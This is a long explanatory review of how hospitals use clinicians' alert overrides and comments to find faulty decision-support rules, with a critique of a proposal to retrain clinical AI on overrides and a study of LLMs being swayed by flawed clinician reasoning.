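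The researchers classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to its stated logic. If a rule worked as written but didn't account for something important in a patient's chart, they classed it as "could be improved". They found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with neither fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of active rules. The true share is probably higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments. The 27% doesn't measure how often the rules misfired, since one wrong alert was enough to count a rule as broken.

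Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the researchers also compared three automatic ways of ranking the 120 rules to see which put the faulty ones near the top.

| What the ranking used | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert shown | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with frustrated wording | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

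The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A random ranking would have an AUC of about 0.5 and put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20, so ranking by comment frequency did slightly worse than chance.

That first ranking measured how often clinicians left a comment, not how often they overrode the alert. A rule that everyone overrode without commenting would rank at the bottom despite its very high override rate. The study therefore doesn't show whether override rates help to find faults. Comment frequency may have failed because clinicians also use the comment box to give ordinary clinical reasons, such as a patient declining a vaccine.

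For the second ranking, the researchers listed words, phrases and punctuation that seemed to express annoyance. They searched for comments containing them, added other signs of annoyance that they found, and removed any that matched too many irrelevant comments. The third ranking used a naive Bayes classifier, which learns which words and pairs of words are typical of comments worth investigating. A person had to label ten comments per rule to train it, and it did barely better than the word list.

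Both scores probably overstate how well the methods work by a little. The researchers built and tested the word list on comments from the same hospital group, and their reviewers could discover a fault only if a comment led them to it. The scores therefore measure how well a quick search predicts what a careful reader of comments would find, not how well it would find broken rules that nobody complained about.

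In the end, Partners continued to have people read the override comments. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the team that maintained the alerts could read all of them. The team began receiving a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

### From a comment to a repair

One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The rule was supposed to produce an alert if potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested in the last 90 days. One clinician overrode the alert with the comment "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). Another complained that it was misfiring because the patient had been tested.

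Investigators found words in a laboratory result field where the rule expected a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that red blood cells had burst in the sample and spoiled the measurement. The alert fired whenever the field contained text, even if the patient had not had a low result in the past 90 days. The team changed the rule to require a numeric result below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

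The comments showed which fact was in dispute, so anyone could look it up, whereas an override rate would have shown only that clinicians rejected the alert. The fall of 503 alerts a week is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't prove that every alert removed was false. If the new rule does only what Aaron and colleagues describe, the alert no longer appears for patients who have had no recent test, although warning about them was part of its original purpose. After a repair, a team should also check that the alert still appears for the patients who need it.

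A fault in one rule may also exist in others. At Partners, an alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The record system classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", and the rule didn't include that class. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same omission in an alert for anaesthetists before heart bypass surgery. The team found it through a single comment, "already received beta blocker". Adding carvedilol to the list of beta blockers cut the number of alerts by 97%.

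Another Partners rule reminded clinicians to order blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including patients who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults that involved how a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts, and others prevented alerts that should have appeared.

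Rubins and colleagues studied feedback at Mass General Brigham, as Partners is now called, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. They could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on an alert and explain their choice. In a sample of 200 comments, half from overrides and half from the face ratings, 19% reported that the alert was wrong for the patient and 14% that it had reached the wrong person. Another 22% gave a clinical reason for making an exception, which needn't indicate a fault. Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day on override comments, and up to half an hour more on closer clinical review.

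Reading override comments once a day is too slow for some faults. At one of the two organisations, a developer changed the rule for an alert about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics, so that it fired for every adult. The change was meant to make it easier to take a screenshot, but it reached the live system by mistake. Complaints came in through the face icons within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Override comments wouldn't have reached the team until the next day. An intake service that sorts hundreds of patients in a morning would need a similarly quick way for staff to report faults.

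The comment box can create a risk. Some clinicians used it to pass on information about a patient, such as that an implant was safe for an MRI scan, but the scanning staff never saw the comment. A triage nurse who types "confused, please reassess" as her reason for an override might also assume that the next clinician will read it.

### A jump in overrides without a fault in the code

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, began with numbers rather than comments. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted clinicians' work between January and June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had a steady trend, and the other three had risen sharply.

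Staff sorted the alerts in two ways. The first was to rank them by how often they fired and look for abrupt changes in the trend, where the frequency at least doubled or fell as steeply. The second was to narrow the data by encounter type, staff role, hospital and department before ranking the alerts. Both methods picked out the same alerts, but the second also showed that overrides were concentrated among nurses, at two hospitals and in the emergency department. The second method took more steps and required knowledge of how each department worked.

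The average override rate was 95.3% for the rising alerts and 95.0% for the steady ones, so it would hardly have distinguished the two groups. Mayo's staff noticed the rising alerts because their volume had changed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review of nursing, similarly advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

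A panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff then discussed why people overrode the most common alerts. Four of the eight steady alerts existed largely to satisfy regulations. The most frequent alert warned physicians that nobody had verified a newly admitted patient's home medicines, and they overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians shared the job of checking those medicines. The alert appeared when a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished, so it could be accurate but useless at that moment.

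One of the rising alerts warned staff when a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The panel didn't know the alert well, so two groups investigated. The technical group reviewed how the alert worked and found no errors in its logic and no changes to the alert during the study. The other group, which included clinical staff and managers from the site, learned that Mayo had ended universal masking for Covid-19 around the time of the jump. After that, staff had to wear masks only around high-risk patients, such as those with weakened immune systems.

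Other circumstances made clinicians at the site more likely to override the alert. The alert's designers intended it for infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors too. Bedside nurses considered the task outside their job, and many of them were new. The site's patients and infection rules were also unusually complex. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

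This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews and the timing of the policy change. The study doesn't trace how that change produced the extra alerts, or report how many of the patients were under the wrong precautions. If most were, the nurses were mostly overriding correct warnings. Silencing the alert would then end the overrides but leave those patients under the wrong precautions, unless the administrators acted on their list. Adjudicating a sample of the overridden alerts would have shown whether most were correct.

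Similar changes could affect an AI at intake. If an emergency department opened a new fast-track area, nurses might suddenly override more level 3 recommendations even though the model and its accuracy had not changed. An investigator who looked only at the software would find nothing wrong. Rubins and colleagues found a simpler example at a community hospital, where an alert prompted doctors to assign each patient a "primary team". The hospital was too small to have such teams, so it turned the alert off.

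### Summarising comments with a language model

Few hospitals can spare an expert to read comments for an hour every day. Vanderbilt's alerts received 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could summarise them. The researchers chose eight alerts with a total of 3,919 comments. For each alert, GPT-4 and two physicians each wrote a summary listing the main reasons for overriding it. Five experts rated the 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

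The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians', with an average of 3.4 against 2.7. Accuracy was the same at 4.5, and clarity scores were close. The paper's abstract also reports that GPT-4's summaries were significantly more useful, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference narrowly missed the study's own threshold for significance. For one alert, about preventing blood clots, many clinicians had commented that the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. One physician's summary left this out and the other's mistook it for an outpatient setting, while GPT-4's interpreted it correctly.

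GPT-4's categories could be too vague to act on. Liu and colleagues contrast its phrase "specific medical circumstances" with a physician's note that the alert recommended the wrong time for a blood test. A programmer would know what to check from the physician's note. The summaries originally included example comments under each reason, but the researchers removed them to keep the experts from guessing which summaries GPT-4 had written. One expert said examples would have helped.

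A summary of common reasons can also omit a rare but decisive one. A single comment exposed the carvedilol fault before bypass surgery, and a list of the main themes might well have dropped it. It would be safer to ask a model to list both the common themes and every comment that disputes a fact in the record. The second list could go straight to a person. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17, so cost is hardly an obstacle. They didn't test whether the summaries led to improvements in any alert.

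Later work at Stanford used comments from a system closer to an AI classifier. From January 2021 to November 2022, four hospital units used a score that estimated each patient's risk of deteriorating. A high score prompted the doctors and nurses to assess the patient together and to record why the patient might be getting worse and what they had done. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (Jeong, Smith and colleagues, 2025) drew on 778 of these comments. The researchers excluded 153 as uninformative and, after further sorting, had ChatGPT assign 560 to categories.

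ChatGPT agreed with a human coder on 82% of the comments about reasons and 83% of those about actions. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had first discussed disagreements on a fifth of the comments with the model and then included those comments in the final test. When they uploaded a spreadsheet instead of pasting in the comments, the model often resorted to matching keywords, and kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 to between 0.2 and 0.4. A hospital would need to check a sample of its own model's coding against a person's. The study supports using a model to sort clinical remarks, but it provides little evidence about finding faults, because the comments weren't necessarily from overrides.

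### When the reasons are missing or meaningless

All these methods depend on clinicians giving useful reasons. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues studied medication alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022). Doctors there overrode 4.2 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, 95.2% of those the software produced. The software asked them to choose a reason from a menu. In 37.7% of overrides the recorded choice was "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

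Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. Four in five of the alerts had appeared as their rules specified. In at least 183 of the 307 cases, therefore, the alert worked as designed and the doctor was still right to override it. For example, a doctor who prescribed nine milligrams of warfarin by combining tablets of different strengths could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs. Duplicate warnings made up 80% of all alerts, so the hospitals didn't need to read any comments to know they should fix these first.

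The 79% isn't an estimate for all the overrides, because the pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most types of alert, including rare ones. The figures for individual alert types are more informative, though each is based on only a few dozen cases. Overriding a duplicate warning was appropriate in 86.5% of the sampled cases, but overriding a warning about a newly recorded drug allergy was appropriate in only 43.2%. Clicking through thousands of harmless duplicate warnings may have made doctors less careful with the allergy warnings.

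Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found still wider variation across 23 studies. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for drug interaction warnings it ranged from 0% to 95%. The hospitals and alerts differed, and each study developed its own criteria for appropriateness. Reviewers also judged an override partly by the reason the clinician had given. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor", and its value depends on whether anyone later does the monitoring.

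Requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override does not guarantee a meaningful one. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected an alert to be false and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of all the alerts, and 98.5% of those where the recorded allergic reaction was potentially life-threatening. Because override rates were so close to 100% throughout, comparing them between groups of patients could reveal very little.

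Masud and colleagues checked the patients' medication histories instead. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% of all alerts they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Prior use of the drug is better evidence of a false alert than a reason picked from a menu, but it isn't proof, because the researchers assumed that these patients had tolerated the drug without checking what happened after each dose.

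Even when an alert's menu is carefully designed, doctors may be able to avoid giving a reason for not following it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to accept it, override it with a reason, or choose "remind me next visit". They overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it 14.6% of the time. Postponing required no explanation, which may be why some doctors did it repeatedly for the same patient.

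Some of the doctors who overrode the alert may still have followed its advice. Patients whose doctors saw the alert were more likely to receive treatment consistent with it (49.9%, compared with 34.6% of other patients), although the doctors seldom completed the orders it offered. The record of acceptances was also unreliable. In four cases a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug by mistake through the alert, and the error was discovered only when the patient pointed it out.

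Clinicians can't override an alert that never appears, so reading overrides won't uncover missing alerts. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that missing alerts were particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions often lasted a long time. Causes included software upgrades, changes to codes and accidental edits to rules. With an AI that classifies every patient, the equivalent failure occurs when the AI assigns too low an urgency level and nobody questions it. An audit of confirmed cases can find these errors.

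### A procedure for AI classifications

The alert studies suggest how an intake service could start with a cluster of overrides and confirm a failure mode. This is an inference, since none of the studies tested the method on an AI that sorts patients at intake. Suppose, for example, that the invented clinic from earlier has two sites and installs a new version of its AI in March.

The clinic first groups its overrides by the reason given, the type of patient, the site and the version of the AI. *Learning from Disagreement* sorts overrides into five types, which could help the clinic classify the reasons. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI, recommends also comparing the AI's suggestion with what the expert chose instead. At the clinic, a hundred changes from level 3 to level 2 would suggest that the AI was under-triaging, while an even mix of upgrades and downgrades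 would be harder to interpret.

Next, the clinic looks for jumps in overrides. The smaller site sees 250 patients a month and normally records about 21 overrides, at the clinic's usual rate of 8.5%. The monthly number would usually vary by chance between about 12 and 30. In March it is 45, while the larger site's rate hardly changes. A jump this large deserves investigation, but smaller jumps often don't. If the clinic compared 100 groups and investigated every one that was more than two standard deviations above its usual number, it would expect two or three false alarms a month. Gaube and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews, perhaps weekly or monthly, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance and software updates.

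Somebody then has to read the cases. Most of the extra overrides at the smaller site are changes from level 3 to level 2 for patients with breathing problems. Several nurses wrote "sats 89%" in their notes, meaning a low oxygen saturation, but the log shows that the AI received a blank for that value. Whoever reads the cases should also look at similar patients whose level the nurse confirmed, and ask whether anything else changed in March, such as staffing or triage policy. Independent adjudicators should then decide which level was correct.

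To reproduce the fault, the clinic runs the saved cases through the new version twice, once with the oxygen reading blank and once with the nurse's figure filled in. If the AI assigns level 3 with the blank and level 2 with the figure, the missing reading explains the error. Running the same cases through the old version would show whether the update introduced the fault. The larger site may have avoided the fault because its monitors send the readings automatically.

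Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a hospital review process for AI failures and explain why rerunning a case to confirm the cause of an error can be difficult. The result may depend on prompt wording, hidden instructions or settings that the vendor has since changed. They recommend saving the AI's input along with the details that a review gate should already log. A language model may also answer differently when given the same case twice, so the clinic would have to run each case many times and compare how often the error occurred. If the error never recurs, its cause remains unconfirmed, even if the clinicians' comments were convincing.

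Mui and colleagues describe each failure by what triggered it, how it arose, how it affected care and what the hospital will do about it. Here, a blank oxygen reading triggers the failure, the AI treats the blank as normal, and breathless patients receive too low an urgency level. The clinic could connect the missing monitors, or stop the AI from classifying breathless patients until someone enters a reading. Retraining the model might also work, but it would take longer and could change the results for other patients. Each repair needs a named owner and a follow-up date.

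Once the clinic knows the cause, it can find affected patients without relying on overrides. It can search its records since March for every patient with a blank oxygen reading, including those whose AI classification a nurse confirmed, and contact anyone who may still be at risk.

Finally, the clinic checks the repair by rerunning the cases that went wrong, along with a set the AI had classified correctly, in case the repair has broken something else. It also watches the override rate at the smaller site, but a return to 21 a month could mean either that the fault is gone or that the nurses have tired of correcting it. An audit of confirmed cases among the site's breathless patients would show which.

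## A proposal to train clinical AI on overrides

At the invented clinic, people read the overrides, traced the fault and fixed it. A developer could instead train the AI on the overrides, so that it gradually learns to recommend what clinicians prefer. *Learning from Disagreement*, by Prabhjot Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude, proposes a way to do this.

The proposal adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to make chatbots more helpful. People choose the better of two answers to the same question. A "reward model" learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Singh and colleagues treat an override as the same kind of choice. They consider it more valuable than an ordinary rater's because the clinician is an expert, her decision has consequences, and the patient's later course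 may show whether she was right.

The proposal's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The AI recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of all recommendations, accepts this one out of habit. A simple count gives two decisions for the drug and one against, but only the internist's gives much evidence of whether the drug suits this patient.

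### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, because each cause requires a different change to the system. Their examples come from the long-term care of chronic illness, so the intake examples below are invented.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change | Invented intake example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The system's inputs, to include the missing information | The nurse sees that a patient is confused, which the software has no field for |
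| Judgement | She has the same facts and disagrees | The reward model | The nurse thinks a man's chest pain warrants level 2, not level 3 |
| Workflow | She agrees, but time, staffing or tools get in the way | Nothing; the developer drops the case from the training data | The fast-track area has closed for the night, so the nurse sends the patient elsewhere |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The system's description of the organisation, to include the rule | Hospital policy puts every feverish newborn at level 2 |
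| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The estimate of her capability; she may also need support | A nurse new to telephone advice sends a caller to hospital because he has never handled that complaint by phone |

The sorting matters a good deal. If a nurse downgrades a patient because the department is full, and the developer treats the downgrade as a clinical judgement, the AI will learn to under-triage.

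Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so a classifier has to estimate the probability of each type from the alternative the clinician chose, her past overrides, what her colleagues do and any reason she gives. If 85% of highly capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, the classifier treats the rejection as more likely to reflect a lack of skill. But a nurse who has noticed a patient's confusion may also be the only one to reject the recommendation. Her reason would distinguish the two cases, but Singh and colleagues want clinicians to give reasons in one or two clicks, because even ten seconds of extra input would be too much in a busy service. A click on "information not in the record" would identify the type of override but not the missing fact.

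Real overrides can also have several causes. *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure*, a 2026 study in Jordan, found that only 34.7% of treating physicians felt fully confident starting these drugs without consulting a cardiologist. That supports the idea of capability overrides. But physicians in public hospitals often cited fears of insurance refusals and legal liability, which training in how to use the drugs wouldn't remove.

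### The preference model

The reward model gives each possible action a value, R, which depends on the patient's state, s, and the organisation's circumstances, c. If the AI recommends r and the clinician could choose a′ instead, the probability that she prefers a′ is

P(a′ over r) = σ(β × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the difference in value into the probability that the clinician prefers a′, which is 50% if the two actions are equally good. The weight β determines how closely the clinician's choices follow the true values. If a′ is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 3 prefers it 95% of the time.

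Singh and colleagues make this weight depend on capability:

β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's capability in one area of medicine, from 0 to 1 (not the kappa that measures agreement between raters). β₀ is the weight every clinician gets, and β₁ sets how much the weight increases with κ, so overrides by clinicians with a higher κ change the reward model more during training.

An override that only adjusts the AI's recommendation carries more information than a plain rejection, because it also shows that the clinician thought the recommendation was nearly right.

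The organisation's circumstances include how it is paid. A clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a cardiology referral, whereas one paid for results does better if the patient starts treatment sooner. Singh and colleagues therefore let the value of an action vary with the contract. This may help explain clinicians' choices, but it would be a poor way to define the right answer at intake, because how the clinic is paid doesn't affect whether a patient can safely wait.

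Singh and colleagues claim too much in believing they are the first to separate raters' competence from their preferences in this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the same formula with β as a measure of each rater's reliability or expertise, and cites examples going back to 2020. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) had already let reliability vary between people and between questions. The newer part of the proposal is applying this separation to clinical overrides, with the five types and the payment contract.

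### When 70% of clinicians reject sound advice

Suppose 50 clinicians receive the heart failure recommendation and the drug is the right choice. Thirty-five override the recommendation because they lack experience with the drug, and 15 experienced clinicians accept it. A naive model that weights every decision equally learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". It is most likely when advice is correct but difficult to follow, which is also when inexperienced clinicians would benefit most from the advice.

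Their remedy is to give the 15 experts more weight. They set κ at about 0.2 for the inexperienced clinicians but give no values for β₀ and β₁, and the result depends on these. Even if every expert has the maximum κ of 1, the recommendation survives only if

15 × (β₀ + β₁) > 35 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁)

which means that β₁ must be more than 2.5 times β₀. If β₁ is twice β₀, the overrides still win by 49 to 45. If it is three times β₀, the experts win by 60 to 56. The formula alone therefore doesn't prevent suppression. Someone has to choose how far a minority of experts can outvote everyone else, and if they choose too high a ratio, a few mistaken experts could remove good advice.

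The example also fits the preference model badly. In that model, a clinician with low capability chooses almost at random, so she rejects a correct recommendation at most half the time. A group in which 70% reject the better option could arise only by chance. Singh and colleagues elsewhere imagine early-career nurse practitioners overriding this recommendation 80% of the time. These clinicians consistently prefer referral because it feels safer, rather than choosing at random. Their overrides would still count as evidence against the drug, even with less weight. The developer could reduce the weight further, but only if the classifier correctly labelled these as capability overrides.

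### Capability measured by agreement with the model

Nobody gives the system a list of capable clinicians. It has to estimate capability and the value of each recommendation from the same decisions, by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and estimate each clinician's capability from how well the model predicts her decisions. A clinician whose decisions it predicts well gets a high κ.
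2. Hold the capability estimates fixed and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with a high κ.

The system repeats these steps until the estimates settle. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that statisticians have used similar methods since 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated patients' true answers from the recorded answers.

For the 50 clinicians, this procedure can settle on either the drug or referral, depending on the first reward model. Let β₀ be 1 and β₁ be 3, and suppose for simplicity that κ is 1 for clinicians whose decision the model predicts and 0 for the rest. If the first reward model comes from guidelines, it favours the drug. The 15 clinicians who accepted the recommendation then get a weight of 4 each and the 35 who overrode it get a weight of 1 each, so the drug wins by 60 to 35. If the first reward model comes from an equal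 count of the decisions, it favours referral. The weights are then reversed, and referral wins by 140 to 15. Further rounds don't change either result. In the second case, the system has suppressed a sound recommendation and rated the experts as incapable.

A real system would judge capability from many decisions, so the experts might gain weight from their decisions on other recommendations, but only if the reward model is already right about most of those. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on creating training data from unreliable sources, gives a guarantee for a related form of estimation, but the guarantee assumes that the sources are right more than half the time on average. In the heart failure example, only 30% of the sources are right.

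Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. They would start with guideline-based recommendations and rough estimates of clinicians' capability based on credentials and experience. That should help, but they would also give all overrides equal weight for the first four to eight weeks. A first reward model trained only on those overrides could start from the wrong answer.

Scoring capability by how well the model predicts a clinician's decisions also rewards unthinking acceptance. The system recommends whatever its reward model values most, so a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking would be predictable and look highly capable. A triage nurse who often notices facts that the software lacks would look less capable with every error she caught, unless the classifier labelled her overrides as context. But the classifier also relies on the capability estimates, and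 Singh and colleagues haven't established that the three interdependent parts will settle on a stable answer.

The paper warns that clinicians may accept the AI's advice without thinking. It suggests giving all decisions little weight at first and watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. Outcomes might later show that a clinician's acceptances were unrelated to what was good for patients, but until then the system would treat automation bias as agreement with its advice.

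How broadly the system defines an area of medicine when it measures capability also matters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case in which two groups of workers each understand a different type of item. In that case, jointly estimating the answers and the workers' accuracy does worse than a simple majority vote. An intake service that gave each nurse a single score for "triage" could have the same problem if some nurses were skilled at assessing children and others at assessing psychiatric emergencies.

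### Shared bias and recommendations that disappear

Accurate capability scores wouldn't stop the AI from learning a mistake that the experts share. If the most experienced clinicians all trained in the same place and picked up the same bad habit, giving their decisions more weight would teach the AI that habit faster than weighting all clinicians equally. Singh and colleagues call this "amplification bias". They recommend comparing the model with guidelines, other sites and patient outcomes, because a model that had learned the experts' mistake would still agree with them and so appear to be working. They also warn that experts may treat patients from different backgrounds differently without a clinical reason. Their framework has no safeguard to keep the AI from learning to do the same, and they consider one necessary before anyone deploys the framework at scale.

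A mistake can become permanent once the AI stops making a recommendation. The paper describes a hypothetical organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. They override the AI's referrals, the reward model assigns referral a lower value, and the AI suggests it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then deteriorate, but the AI never suggested referring them, so their records contain no override to learn from. The override rate falls and the capability estimates settle, so the system appears to be improving.

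An AI that assigns every patient an acuity level can't stop giving output in this way, but retraining on overrides can still remove an accurate warning. Suppose the AI correctly puts some older patients at level 2, and nurses who tend to under-triage older people keep changing them to level 3. After retraining, the AI recommends level 3 and the nurses confirm it. A nurse who recognised the danger could still change the level to 2, but the nurses who most needed the warning would no longer get it.

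Singh and colleagues propose monitoring what the AI has stopped recommending, and using cases kept out of training to test recommendations that the model now rates poorly. A clinic could use past cases from its confirmed-case audits, for which independent experts have already decided the correct level. It would run each new version of the model on these cases and reject the version if it moved too many patients to a lower level.

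### Patient outcomes as an outside check

The proposal tries to avoid circularity by comparing the finished reward model with patient outcomes. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes in cases kept out of training, the developer rejects the model and starts again with firmer assumptions about who is capable. This check could catch the model that wrongly favours referral if the outcomes are available and the developer can tell what caused them.

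Outcomes are often missing because patients change insurers or go to hospitals outside the network. Records also capture a death or an admission far better than a slow loss of function.

Finding the cause is harder. Suppose a nurse raises a patient from level 3 to level 2, doctors treat the patient's sepsis within the hour, and the patient avoids intensive care. Comparing levels with outcomes would make the override look needless, because the patient didn't need intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model becoming a "victim of its own success". Retraining on such outcomes teaches the AI to rate similar patients as less urgent.

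The opposite loop makes a bad prediction come true. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital gives artificial lungs only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get one and die. After retraining on their deaths, the model lowers the predicted chance of survival to 0%.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated such a loop with intensive care records. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true because clinicians acted on it. Models retrained each year got worse, while their accuracy against the recorded outcomes could look stable or even improve. Human correction helped, and the models deteriorated less when it fixed half of the false predictions at random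 than when a stricter threshold halved their number. Real reviewers don't catch errors at random, so a review gate may protect later versions less well than the simulation suggests.

Estimates of the damage vary. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, its ability to avoid flagging patients who won't have the outcome, after one retraining. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, found a much smaller effect for CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining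 reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. Excluding patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate from the retraining data seemed to help. The Toronto figures are more realistic because they draw on a working system, but an intake AI that influences how soon every patient sees a doctor could have a larger effect on the outcomes it predicts.

Singh and colleagues accept that the outcome check needs methods for separating cause from coincidence, and they name several without developing them. One is to compare otherwise similar patients, some for whom the clinician accepted the advice and some for whom the clinician overrode it. Such methods generally assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Overrides often break this assumption, since a clinician may override the advice because she has noticed something that isn't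 in the records.

### From chronic care to a single encounter

The framework suits chronic care better than intake. Singh and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, or 10,000 to 15,000 in six months. The same patients return, so the system can record whether their blood pressure fell after a change of drug. The invented clinic records only 848 overrides a year. If 20 nurses share the work, each makes about 42, and if the system measures capability separately for five kinds of complaint, it has about eight overrides per nurse for each kind. It would have many more confirmations, but these are the decisions most likely to involve no judgement. Many patients also leave after one visit, and the clinic may never learn what was wrong with them.

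No published results show that the framework works even in chronic care. Singh and colleagues say it grew out of work on a single platform and that validation is under way. They also have a commercial interest in it. STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care* (2025) reports that Altitude raised $5.4 million for AI to improve nurse practitioners' skills. Singh and colleagues argue that companies which collect overrides from the first day gain a growing advantage, and they praise ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme that rewards results, as the clearest example of the right incentives. Preqin, an investment database, gives Altitude's name as Altitude Cares Inc. In April 2026, CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, listed a company of that name among the organisations it had accepted for ACCESS, though acceptance did not guarantee participation.

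The argument could still be right, and the paper discusses more openly than most how the system could fail. But training an AI automatically on overrides needs much stronger evidence, starting with a test of whether the capability scores match independent judgements of clinicians' skill.

### When the AI adopts the clinician's mistake

A clinician's mistake can influence an AI without any retraining if the AI reads her opinion before giving its own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran 21 configurations of eight language models, each with the case alone, with expert reasoning added, and with flawed reasoning added. The flawed reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.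 They told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. Flawed reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o also repeated, at least once in 20 attempts, 77.8% of the suggested steps that could have led to a patient's death. The most resistant configuration, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, repeated 11.1%.

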